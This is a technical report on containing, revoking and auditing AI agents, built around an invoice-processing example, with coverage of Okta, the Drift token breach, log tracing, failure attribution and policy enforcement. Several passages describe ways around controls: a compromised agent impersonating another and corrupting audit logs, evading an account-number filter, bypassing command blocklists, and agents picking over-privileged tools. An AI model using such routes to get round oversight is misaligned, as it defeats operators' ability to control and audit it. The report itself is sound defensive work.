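A broker can separate agents that share a key. The broker alone holds the company's mail key, and it gives each agent a narrower credential that only the broker accepts. When A2 sends an e-mail request, the broker checks A2's credential, then forwards the request with the real key. The operator can cancel A2's credential without affecting A1 or A3, and can replace the mail key without reconfiguring any of them.

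Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), an AI-written French summary, describes a test of a related arrangement that combines products from Okta and Amazon. An administrator first approves the applications an agent may reach. When a user asks the agent to do something, Okta checks that the agent is active, that the user is assigned to it and that an administrator has connected it to the service. Okta then issues a single-use permit. An Amazon component exchanges the permit for an access token, which names the user and the agent and lasts five minutes. The agent's own code never receives these credentials.

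During the test, someone removed one user's assignment to the agent. Okta began refusing new requests in about a second, and the tokens already in use expired within five minutes. The extra steps added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds. The removal applied only to one person's use of one agent, which is more precise than disabling a shared API key, so the agent could presumably keep working for everyone else.

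A broker works only if the agent has no way around it, so the company has to cancel every older copy of the mail key. The mail service still receives the same key for all three agents, so the broker has to do the blocking. When the agents use MCP, the tool server may act as the broker, since it signs in to the service behind it. South found in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how the tool server signs in, and that developers often relied on custom arrangements. An operator would need to find out whether a particular tool server checks A2's credential on every call or uses its own key for anyone who connects. A broker is also an attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over may gain every key it holds.

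### Okta's kill switch

In its product announcement, Okta advertises a "kill switch" for AI agents that can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strays from its mission. An Okta support article describes a slower process. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server, which issues tokens for particular services. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless an administrator revokes them separately.

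For now, customers have to trigger the switch manually, although Okta plans to add automatic triggers. For a nearly immediate response, Okta tells them to set up monitoring alerts and write instructions for staff to follow. The support article is therefore a better basis for an operator's plans than the announcement.

The agent's record, which belongs to one agent, is the narrowest of the three. According to Okta's *AI agents*, an agent with an inactive record cannot authenticate or connect to resources. Deactivating the record does not affect the agent's credentials, owners or user sign-on settings, according to the company's guide to status types. If a deactivated agent's requests pass through Okta's Agent Gateway, Okta blocks them even when they carry unexpired tokens. For agents that use the gateway, the first step alone comes fairly close to what the announcement promises.

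The linked application controls which people can use the agent. One application can have several agents linked to it, according to Okta's *AI Agent Registrations*. If the company linked A1, A2 and A3 to the same application, disabling that application to stop A2 would also prevent clerks from signing in to A1 and A3.

Disabling the authorization server may affect the most people. If a company uses the default server for everything, disabling it to stop A2 could also cut off new tokens for A1, A3 and business software unrelated to AI. Okta's *Renaming Custom Authorization Servers Impact* warns that even renaming that server affects the applications configured on it. Other agents may depend on the server too, since Okta's *Add AI agents manually* requires one before other agents and services can call an agent. Before changing the server, an administrator should run the command in Okta's developer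 documentation that lists every program for which the server has issued tokens. Okta also describes managing those tokens one program at a time.

Okta also lets an administrator switch off smaller parts of an agent's access, though its kill switch instructions leave this out. A resource connection links one agent to one resource, such as the authorization server for a customer database, and can be deactivated separately. A connection can also exclude certain scopes. Okta's *AI Agent Connections* gives an example that withholds administrative rights to change or delete records in a customer database. If the mail service has its own connection, the invoice company could deactivate it to stop A2's e-mails and leave A2's payments running. Deactivating the agent's public key is less useful, because Okta allows it only when the agent has at least two keys.

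### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, also sells a separate platform for sales teams. Drift connects to other systems its customers use, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's code repositories between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intruder targeted hundreds of systems.

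The intruder used the chat agent's tokens, so its requests looked to Salesforce like requests from Drift, though the agent itself had done nothing wrong. To stop the intruder, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's connection to Salesforce on August 20. Administrators at customer companies had to sign in again to restore the connection, even if the intruder had never touched their data.

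Revoking all the tokens was reasonable, since nobody could be sure which ones the intruder still had. Restricting where the tokens could be used from might have helped earlier, though. Salesloft later told customers that genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses and that they should treat anything else as suspect. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses, the intruder's requests from elsewhere would have failed while the chat agent stayed connected. The restriction would not have stopped requests from inside Drift's own environment, which the intruder had also entered. Key-bound tokens would have had a similar weakness if Drift kept the private keys alongside the tokens.

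The revocation also did not cover several other credentials. On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had taken tokens for Drift's e-mail connection and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which had presumably remained valid after the Salesforce ones stopped working. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to cancel each key themselves through the service that issued it. The intruder had also searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those, so Larsen and colleagues urged customers to search their data for such secrets and replace any they found.

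Salesforce then disabled more than Drift. According to its *Unusual Activity in a Third Party Connected App* (2025), the company disabled Drift's connection early on August 28 and announced about 15 hours later that it had disabled every Salesloft integration. Salesloft said there was no evidence of malicious activity on its sales platform. Until Salesforce restored the other integrations on September 7, sales teams could not synchronise records between Salesforce and Salesloft, and their forecasts were out of date or unavailable. They could still make calls and send e-mails, and Salesloft's own AI agents kept working from the last synchronised data. Salesloft took Drift offline from September 5 to 16, so the chat agent disappeared from customers' websites.

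A single customer could cut off the app for itself without affecting others. Workday, a business software company, learned of the problem on August 23, disconnected the app from its own systems and invalidated Drift's tokens there. But a customer could do this only if it knew about the problem and had someone available to act. Salesforce could protect every customer at once by disabling the whole app, and it later did the same with another app, Klue Battlecards. Salesforce's *Third-Party App Integration Disabled* reports possible unauthorised access to only a subset of customer data in that case, but no organisation could connect through the app until further notice.

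## Tracing an action to the agent and credential behind it

Before choosing what to disable, an operator has to find out which agent sent the harmful message and which credential it used. Several systems each record only part of the event.

### Four records behind one e-mail

Suppose a supplier tells the invoice company that an e-mail gave the wrong account number. The operator can work backwards through four records:

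- The mail service's log has the time, the recipient and the credential.
- The gateway's log lists the tool calls that passed through it.
- The identity provider's sign-in log shows which identity received which token.
- The agent runtime, the software that runs the agent, may keep a trace of the clerk's request, the model's replies and each tool call.

The operator can move from one record to the next only if both contain the same identifying value.

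| Join | Field that both records need | What the operator cannot separate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail log to gateway log | The message ID, a unique label on each e-mail | Similar e-mails that different agents sent at about the same time |
| Gateway log to sign-in log | The token's ID | Agents that use the same account |
| Sign-in log to runtime trace | The token's ID, plus an ID for the task | Running copies of one agent, and the tasks each was doing |

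Missing fields do the most harm when agents share something, such as the mail credential that A1, A2 and A3 use. If the gateway checks a separate credential for each agent and logs the message ID, the operator can still trace the message to A2. Otherwise the operator has to match records by time and recipient, which fails if A1 and A2 wrote to the same supplier within a few seconds.

A2 can use one token for many invoices, so the token identifies A2 but not the invoice it was working on. The last join therefore needs a task ID, which each tool call has to carry and both the gateway and the runtime have to log.

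*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a review of agents in finance, describes an institution that had to add such a field. Its agents helped check new customers' identities. The logs of their MCP calls were good enough for debugging but lacked the case number, so an auditor could not reliably trace a refused application to the documents and policy checks behind it. The institution required the case number as a header on every tool call and logged it with every response. Internal audit could then reconstruct all the tool calls for any case from its number alone. An invoice number could do the same for A2.

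The operator also has to consider who writes each record. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested a group of agents for clinical research, one of which was compromised. A standard containment design restricted the routes the compromised agent could use, but that agent could still pose as another and corrupt the record of who did what. They closed the gaps they tested by taking each agent's identity from its credentials, limiting access to each agent's work and protecting the log.

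*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logging inside the runtime from logging at a boundary such as a gateway. The runtime has direct access to details such as the plan the agent was following. A gateway has access to fewer details, but the gateway's log would be harder for A2 to falsify. If the two logs differ on who made a call, it is usually safer to rely on the gateway's.

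### Following a token through Microsoft's logs

Microsoft puts a unique identifier in every access token that Entra issues, and several of its services copy the identifier into their own logs. The name of the field varies:

| Log | Token's ID | Session's ID |
|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-in log | Unique Token Identifier | Session ID |
| Exchange Online audit log (e-mail) | UniqueTokenId | AADSessionId |
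| Microsoft Graph activity log (requests to Microsoft's cloud services) | SignInActivityId | SessionId |

Suppose A2 has its own token and sends its e-mail through Exchange Online. The operator finds the message in the Exchange log, copies the token's ID and searches the sign-in log for it. The matching entry shows which identity obtained the token. The operator can then search the other logs for everything else anyone did with the token, such as reading files in SharePoint.

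The session ID links all the tokens that stem from one interactive sign-in by a user, so it would connect A2's work for a clerk with other activity in the clerk's session. An agent that works unattended has no such sign-in, so the token's ID is probably the only link. Microsoft warns that these identifiers are missing from some Exchange entries that combine several events and some that background processes create.

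Once the operator has an identity, they can check whether it belongs to an agent by using a filter in the sign-in log that separates agent identities, blueprints and agents' user accounts from everything else. Agents can sign in with their own permissions or a user's, so their entries may appear in any of four sign-in logs, and the operator should search them all. Entra's audit log, which covers operations such as creating or changing an account, has an agent type field and a blueprint ID. Starting from A2, the operator could use the blueprint ID to find A1 and A3.

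An agent with its own user account is easier to miss in the logs. According to Microsoft, the Graph activity log records its requests as a user's, with the account's ID in the user column. Requests from an ordinary agent identity appear as an application's. In both cases the operator has to join the entry to the sign-in log to learn that an agent made the request. An operator who searches only for applications would miss the e-mails that A2 sent through its user account, and might conclude that a person had sent them.

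Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the audit log distinguishes agents. Its guide to agent logs describes the agent type field, but its FAQ says that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default and tells administrators to look up each identity separately. The FAQ may be out of date. Software that reads the audit log through Microsoft Graph receives the value for agents' user accounts only if it adds a particular header to its request. A company can find out what its logs record by having a test agent do something harmless and checking what appears in each log.

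The agent identity is also the most specific identifier in Entra's logs, and several running copies of A2 may share it. The runtime has to supply an ID that distinguishes the copies.

### What to record for each tool call

Surapani and colleagues list seven things that describe a tool call. Existing standards can carry all of them, though no single standard does.

| Part of the record | In the invoice case | Where a standard carries it |
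|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals (the people and agents whose authority the call uses) | The clerk, then A2 | The subject and actor fields of an OAuth token |
| Operation | Send an e-mail | The tool name in an MCP call |
| Object | The supplier's address | The arguments of an MCP call, or a detailed OAuth permission |
| Arguments | The subject and text, with the account number | The arguments of an MCP call |
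| Scope | "email.send" | The scope field of an OAuth token |
| Session and time | The work on invoice 812 | Trace identifiers, in W3C Trace Context |
| Source of the content | A note that A2 saved last week | W3C PROV-DM |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the last two standards. Trace Context defines a header with one ID for the whole trace and another for the step that made the request. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, uses the same kind of IDs and calls each step a span. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies these IDs to agents that call one another. Its sample log entry has an ID for the workflow, one for the current span and one for the parent span that started it. If A2 asks a helper to send the e-mail, the operator can follow the parent IDs from the helper back to A2. The entry also names both agents and the scopes,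 but it has no field for the arguments, so the operator could not tell from it which account number the helper sent.

PROV-DM describes where things came from. It has terms for a piece of data, the activity that produced it and whoever was responsible, and for relations such as "was derived from" and "acted on behalf of". A company could use these to record that A2 took an account number from a note, and that the note came from an e-mail.

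*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, recommends recording the source of each argument in a tool call separately, as well as what the agent later does with the result. In the invoice case, the supplier's address may come from the ledger and the account number from A2's notes. If the log records only that A2 read both before writing, the operator won't know whether to correct the ledger or the notes.

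A record can also include the reason a system allowed the call. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links the session, the agent's plan, the tool call, the token and the version of the policy that permitted the call. An investigator could then find the calls in a session that used a certain token after the agent changed its plan. If A2's bad e-mails all came after such a change, the change would be a useful lead.

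Full records take up a lot of space, are slow to search, and may contain personal data that would be valuable to a thief. Surapani and colleagues mention keeping full histories for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. For the invoice company, that might mean keeping full records of any message that contains bank details.

Many companies seem far from this. In a 2026 survey cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. The survey was by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, an identity software company.

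### When the log names the wrong thing to fix

A log can be entirely correct in naming A2 and still mislead the operator about why the e-mail was wrong. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two maps apart: one of who gave authority to whom, and one of where information came from. The first leads from the e-mail to A2 and the clerk. The second may lead somewhere else:

- A shared memory. A1 saved a wrong account number, and A2 later read it.
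- A document. A forged letter announced new bank details for the supplier, and A2 believed it.
- A tool description. A malicious tool can use its description to steer agents, and an honest description can stop matching what the tool does after an update.
- A common prompt. The template tells every agent to use the most recent account number it can find, whatever the source.

Disabling A2 would leave any of these in place for the other agents. The operator can check quickly by looking for the wrong number in the other agents' records. If A3 has read the same note but has not yet written to the supplier, the operator should correct the note before A3 uses it.

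Patlan and colleagues, cited by Surapani and colleagues, show that agents can be more vulnerable to malicious entries in their memory than to malicious instructions they receive directly, because they treat the entries as established history.

Problems inherited from earlier work can be common. In ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs, they fixed 58.9 percent when they started from a correct copy of the code each time, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on earlier work. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that the inherited code accounted for 48 percent of the later failures. Invoice work differs from programming, but agents that build on stored notes face a similar risk.

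The trace may not show the model's full input. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the files that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, leaves behind. Investigators could often reconstruct the path from a user's request through the model's reasoning to a tool call, but OpenClaw does not store the full text it assembles for the model at each step. Even a complete record may allow more than one explanation, according to the study, because models are not fully predictable.

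### Finding the responsible agent automatically

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tested whether a model can find the fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on research questions. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the cases before they discussed them.

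The labels rest on the idea of a decisive error. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed had agent $i$ acted correctly at step $t$. The error is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0,$$

that is, if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Where several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

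Zhang and colleagues had models read each log whole, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half to search next. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. Their dataset, Who&When, has since become a common benchmark, and newer methods do considerably better on it.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to trace the final error back through the steps that passed it on, then judge which correction would have prevented the task from failing. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses fixed rules to select the steps a model should examine. The rules start from the final result and follow handoffs between agents and recurring numbers or other distinctive text, much as an investigator would trace an account number through logs.

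| Study | Failures | Model | Correct answer given? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When, all 184 | Best result for each measure | Average of with and without | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, 58 from a hand-built system | GPT-4o | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, 126 from automatically built systems | GPT-4o | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
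| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | Who&When, all 184 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | LongRCA, 1,140 longer runs | GLM-5.3-Flash | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the models and conditions differ. Run length appears to matter a good deal. The LongRCA runs average 156 steps, compared with about 9 for the automatically built systems in Who&When and 52 for the hand-built one. The invoice company would have the correct answer to give the model, because the supplier knows its own account number.

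A model asked to trace a failure can name the right agent for the wrong reason. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in only 6.9 percent. For revocation, the agent seems to matter more than the step, because an operator can disable an agent but not a past step. But an operator who acted on an answer with the right agent and the wrong step might stop that agent and never find the note or document that misled it.

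The traces in these tests already show which agent took each step, as a log would, so the tests measure how well a model can decide whose mistake mattered. An operator with good logs also knows that A2 sent the e-mail, but starts from one specific wrong number instead of a whole failed task. Finding the mistake should be easier from there, though none of these studies tested that.

Some high scores on other data mean little. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always choosing the last step as the one at fault, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on their data. In most of those failures, a customer service agent gave up, and the point where it stopped was labeled as the step at fault. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and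 on those the rule did little better than chance. Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on other data.

### Testing a suspected cause by replay

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but their experts judged this by reading transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent to an earlier point, change only the suspected part of its history and let it continue.

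Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 dataset, contains 12,326 runs that had succeeded but failed after its creators inserted one error into each (*ReCast*, 2026). The creators therefore know which error caused each failure, though inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score the diagnosis itself. Their agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and sending e-mails. After a failure, a second model picks one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the shop to its state before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent carry on, five times over. They also replay the original action five times, because the agent might succeed on a second attempt anyway. The score is

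$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success rate with the new action} - \text{success rate with the original action}.$$

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, scored 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five failures that no model repaired. Requiring one strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the shortcut that Naagarajan and Streif describe does not work here. But a successful repair doesn't have to identify the original cause. For example, replacing A2's e-mail with a correct one would repair the outcome but leave the wrong number in its notes.

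The invoice company could run a more direct test by restoring a copy of A2 to the moment before the e-mail, disconnecting it from the real mail service, and running it several times with its original notes and several times with corrected ones. If the wrong number appears only with the original notes, the notes are very likely the cause. If it appears with both, the operator should look at the supplier directory or the prompt next. The company can do this only if it has kept A2's prompt, memory and tool results as they were.

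Restored copies of an agent can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more frequent. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The company should therefore compare its unedited replays with what A2 did, as well as with each other. If another company hosts A2's model, exact replay may be impossible, and the operator would have to compare how often the error occurs over many runs.

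## Sorting actions into classes that can be blocked separately

Suppose A2 now has its own credential at the company's gateway, so a rule can apply to A2 alone, and the operator finds in the logs that A2 sent a supplier the wrong account number through the mail tool. Removing A2's access to mail would stop such messages, but it would also stop every confirmation and reminder A2 sends. To block only some of A2's mail, the operator needs an action class, which is a set of tool calls or effects that one rule treats alike. The operator also needs to apply the rule at a point where calls in the class can be distinguished from other calls.

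### One rule at five levels

The operator wants a rule that A2 may not send bank details to suppliers, and can write it at any of five levels:

| Level | Rule | Legitimate actions it also stops | Unwanted actions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | A2 may not use the mail tool | Reading replies, and all of A2's other e-mails | Bank details that A2 sends with another tool |
| Operation | A2 may not call "send e-mail" | All of A2's other e-mails | The same, plus replies and forwarded messages if the tool has separate operations for them |
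| Operation with certain arguments | A2 may not e-mail a supplier's address if the text contains an account number | Messages with other numbers that look like one | Numbers in an attachment, and suppliers missing from the list |
| Kind of effect | A2 may not disclose bank details outside the company, whatever the tool | Disclosures to others, such as the company's own bank | Disclosures through tools with the wrong label |
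| Sequence of actions | A2 may not write to a supplier after reading bank details in the same session | Messages that don't mention the details | Details that A2 read in an earlier session and still remembers |

The rule about arguments comes closest to the revocation target, but neither "supplier" nor "bank details" is an argument of an e-mail call, so the operator has to provide a list of suppliers' addresses and a pattern that matches account numbers. If either is incomplete, messages that should be blocked can get through.

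A rule about effects can cover tools the operator hasn't thought of, if someone has sorted the tools by effect. For a small set, a person can do this by hand. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a common test of how well agents resist hostile instructions, into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that change something or contact someone, and one that fetches web pages. Fetching a page can send data out, even though it looks like reading. For example, A2 could disclose an account number by including it in an address it requests.

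There are too many public tools to sort by hand. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A model sorted them by whether they read, reason or act. People who checked samples agreed with its labels 81 percent of the time.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how such labelling mistakes affect a rule. A model labelled each tool's effects, such as spending, sending or deleting, based on its name, description and expected inputs. Yan then simulated a ban on each kind of action and compared the results with labels from human annotators. The bans missed 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those they should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11 percent,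 but the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so a typical company might see fewer errors.

### OAuth scopes

Scopes are the most familiar way to express action classes. They usually distinguish services and operations but not recipients or texts. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables to examine how finely scopes divide operations. Google's table covers 23,852 operations.

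Of the Google operations that need a scope, 46 percent accept any one of two or more scopes, and one operation has 73 alternatives. As with credentials, A2 therefore loses an operation only when the operator has withdrawn every scope that permits it. For example, withdrawing a scope for sending e-mail doesn't stop A2 from sending e-mail if it also holds a scope for managing the whole mailbox.

Replacing a broad scope with a narrower one can also be difficult because there may be no single narrowest choice. This was true of about 30 percent of the tasks Xu built from Microsoft's table and 3 percent of those built from Google's. For example, an agent that reads project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use either of two scopes. One permits 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and the other permits 565, 61 of which change something. The safer choice depends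 on whether the operator worries more about what the agent can access or what it can change.

Microsoft's privilege ratings, which run from 1 to 4, don't always help with this choice. Two permissions that let an agent list and create permission grants both have the top rating, although one covers 355 types of request and the other covers 11.

Developers may also request more permissions than their tools need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for outside services with the actions they offered. ChatGPT's Gmail connection had permission for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete e-mails, although its advertised features only read them. An operator who looked only at the advertised features would misjudge what withdrawing that permission stops and what leaving it in place allows.

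### Detailed permissions and tool annotations

RFC 9396, the standard for Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the scope's label with a structured record. The record has a type and can list actions, locations and other fields that the service defines for that type. For a payment, those other fields might be the amount, the payee and the account. The company could then let A2 pay one supplier 480 euros rather than submit any payment.

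This works well for payments, because A2 has the amount and the payee before it requests the token. It is less useful for e-mails. A mail service could define a field for the recipient, but the identity provider still wouldn't receive the text. A field also doesn't restrict anything unless the service that receives the token checks the field.

MCP has a simpler system of annotations, in which a tool's author can state whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with outside systems. Nobody else has to confirm these statements. The MCP specification tells developers to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and Yan points out that no central authority checks whether tools' names and descriptions fully describe their effects.

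Even accurate annotations would be too coarse for the invoice company. An e-mail tool and a payment tool could have the same four annotations, so a rule based on them could not stop A2's e-mails without also stopping its payments.

### A short policy and two calls

A policy language lets an operator specify the agent, the operation and the arguments in one rule. In Cedar, an open language that Amazon developed, a policy permits or forbids a principal (here, an agent) to take an action on a resource, and can add conditions. If one policy permits a request and another forbids it, Cedar denies the request.

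Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, argue that existing policy languages don't suit agents, whose permissions may need to change in the middle of a task. Their system, also called Progent, applies rules to the names and arguments of tool calls. In its notation, the policy for A2 might look like this:

```
forbid send_email when {
  to in ["billing@northmill.example"]
  and body match "[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}"
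}
allow send_email when { true }
```

Northmill is one of the suppliers. The pattern fits an IBAN, an international account number with two letters, two digits and then a longer string of letters and digits. Progent checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Suppose A2 makes two calls:

- `send_email(to="billing@northmill.example", body="Invoice 812 has arrived.")` The recipient is on the list, but the text contains no account number, so the "forbid" rule doesn't apply. The "allow" rule does, and the message goes out.
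- `send_email(to="billing@northmill.example", body="We will pay into DE89370400440532013000.")` Both conditions of the "forbid" rule hold, so Progent blocks the call.

If A2 put a space after every four characters, as people often do with an IBAN, the pattern would not match and the message would go out. The operator could extend the pattern to allow spaces, but A2 could still write the number in words or attach it as an image.

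Progent normally has a model write the rules for each task and update them as the agent learns more. The model might therefore restore a permission that the operator had removed. To prevent this, the operator can put the ban in a fixed policy that covers every task and that a task's own rules cannot override.

Progent also limits changes to a task's own rules. Write $A(P)$ for the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

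$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

so that it allows nothing the old one did not. A logic solver checks this, and any other change needs approval.

When Progent blocks a call, by default it returns an error message with instructions to "try other tools or arguments" and continue with the task. After a revocation, this message carries the same risk as MCP's retry messages, so it would be safer to have Progent end the run or ask the user what to do.

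### What each enforcement point can check

Because each enforcement point receives different information, the operator's choice among them limits how narrow a rule can be.

| Enforcement point | Information available there | Narrowest rule it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | The agent, the user, the service and the scopes | No new tokens that let A2 send e-mail |
| Tool gateway | A2's credential, the tool and, if it reads the whole call, the arguments | No e-mails from A2 to suppliers with account numbers in the text |
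| Mail service | The credential, the recipient and the text | The same, but for all three agents if they share a credential there |
| Operating system or network | The program, its files and the addresses it contacts | No connection from A2's program to the mail service |
| Access to the model | The conversation, the list of tools and the calls the model proposes | No proposals for such e-mails, if a proxy filters the model's replies |

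The gateway is the best place for this rule, but many companies may have no check there. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent had but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised. With such a framework, the operator could take the mail tool away from A2 but would have to add a check to block only some uses of it.

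The mail service can apply limits specific to a clerk only if it receives the identity of the clerk A2 is working for. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists failure to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake. Without that identity, every call runs with the agent's own permissions, whoever asked for it.

Controls in the operating system or the network usually have the least information about what an action means. A network filter may be able to identify the mail service's address but not read an encrypted message. These controls can, however, cover calls that bypass the gateway. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that confine the programs behind MCP tools, and one that checks, at the moment of use, which object a request will reach. Such controls are more precise when the company's rules correspond closely to the files, programs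 and requests that the controls can distinguish.

Cutting off A2's access to the model would prevent it from choosing any further actions, including the payments the operator wants to continue. A proxy between the two can be more selective, and Progent includes one, but it cannot control tools built into the agent because their calls do not pass through it.

### Shells and browsers

Some tools can produce almost any effect. A shell, for example, runs whatever commands it receives. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a coding agent has one tool that reads files, two that write them, and a shell. The table of tools labels the shell's effect "Exec", for "execute". If A2 had a shell, it could send e-mails without calling the mail tool, by using a mail program, a short script or a web request.

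General-purpose tools of this kind made up 14.3 percent of the tools Stein counted but 45.4 percent of downloads. Over the same 16 months, the share of downloads for tools that act, rather than read or reason, rose from 27 to 65 percent. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since someone may install a tool once and use it constantly or never. Still, many agents probably have at least one tool that a rule based on tool names barely restricts.

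One response is to block particular commands. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews a study in which a model found ways around most of the blocklists taken from public code. Listing the commands an agent may use and blocking the rest is safer. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* recognises common programs that only read or search files, and a company could start with a similar list. A2 probably doesn't need a shell for invoices, so the simplest solution would be to remove its shell access.

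Browsers raise a similar problem, because a tool call may specify only where to click. Progent's rules do not cover clicks on a screen, and a gateway that receives only a position cannot distinguish "send" from "cancel". Rashidi describes a system called ceLLMate that checks the browser's web requests instead, on the reasoning that any click that changes something on a website must eventually produce a request to that site. But to apply A2's rule there, someone would have to work out how each webmail service represents a message in its requests.

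### Other routes to the same effect

Even without a shell, A2 could give a supplier an account number through a payment's reference line, a shared document or the supplier's own website. The operator can look for such routes by checking whether each of A2's tools can carry text to a supplier.

A2 may not use the most obvious or most limited tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between tools with different levels of privilege. Six of 11 agents used a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases. An operator who disabled only the narrow tool might therefore stop very little.

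In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan recommends that companies limit agents' credentials to what each task needs before relying on detecting misuse, because an agent cannot misuse a credential that it doesn't have. This would close many alternative routes at once, but not those that A2 needs for its work, such as a payment with a reference line.

### Harmless steps that add up

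A series of permitted actions can have a forbidden result. Suppose A2 copies a wrong account number from its notes into a supplier's record. At the end of the month, an ordinary billing program e-mails each supplier a copy of its record. A2's update and the billing program's e-mail were both allowed, but the supplier still receives the wrong number.

Noyan suggests rules that prohibit certain combinations of capabilities. The company might prevent any agent that can edit bank details from also writing to suppliers. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that work with individual calls instead. Some keep a history of the session and reject prohibited combinations, while others check the order of calls or track values from one call to the next.

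These systems can only take into account the steps they observe. A monitor that covers A2's tool calls would log the change to the supplier's record but not the later e-mail from the billing program. The operator could prevent this outcome only by stopping A2 from editing bank details.

A limit on total spending can also fail when payments are checked simultaneously. Zhou and Zhang note that one system's guarantee depends on deciding calls one at a time. Suppose a rule lets A2 spend 1,000 euros a day, and A2 submits two payments of 800 euros at once. If the system checks both against the day's spending before recording either, it will approve both. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

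### Tools that change after approval

A rule can stop working when somebody changes the tool it covers, a problem known as tool drift. Suppose the company has blocked account numbers in the text of A2's e-mails. The e-mail tool's developer then adds an option to attach the supplier's record. The account number can now go out in the attachment, which the rule doesn't check.

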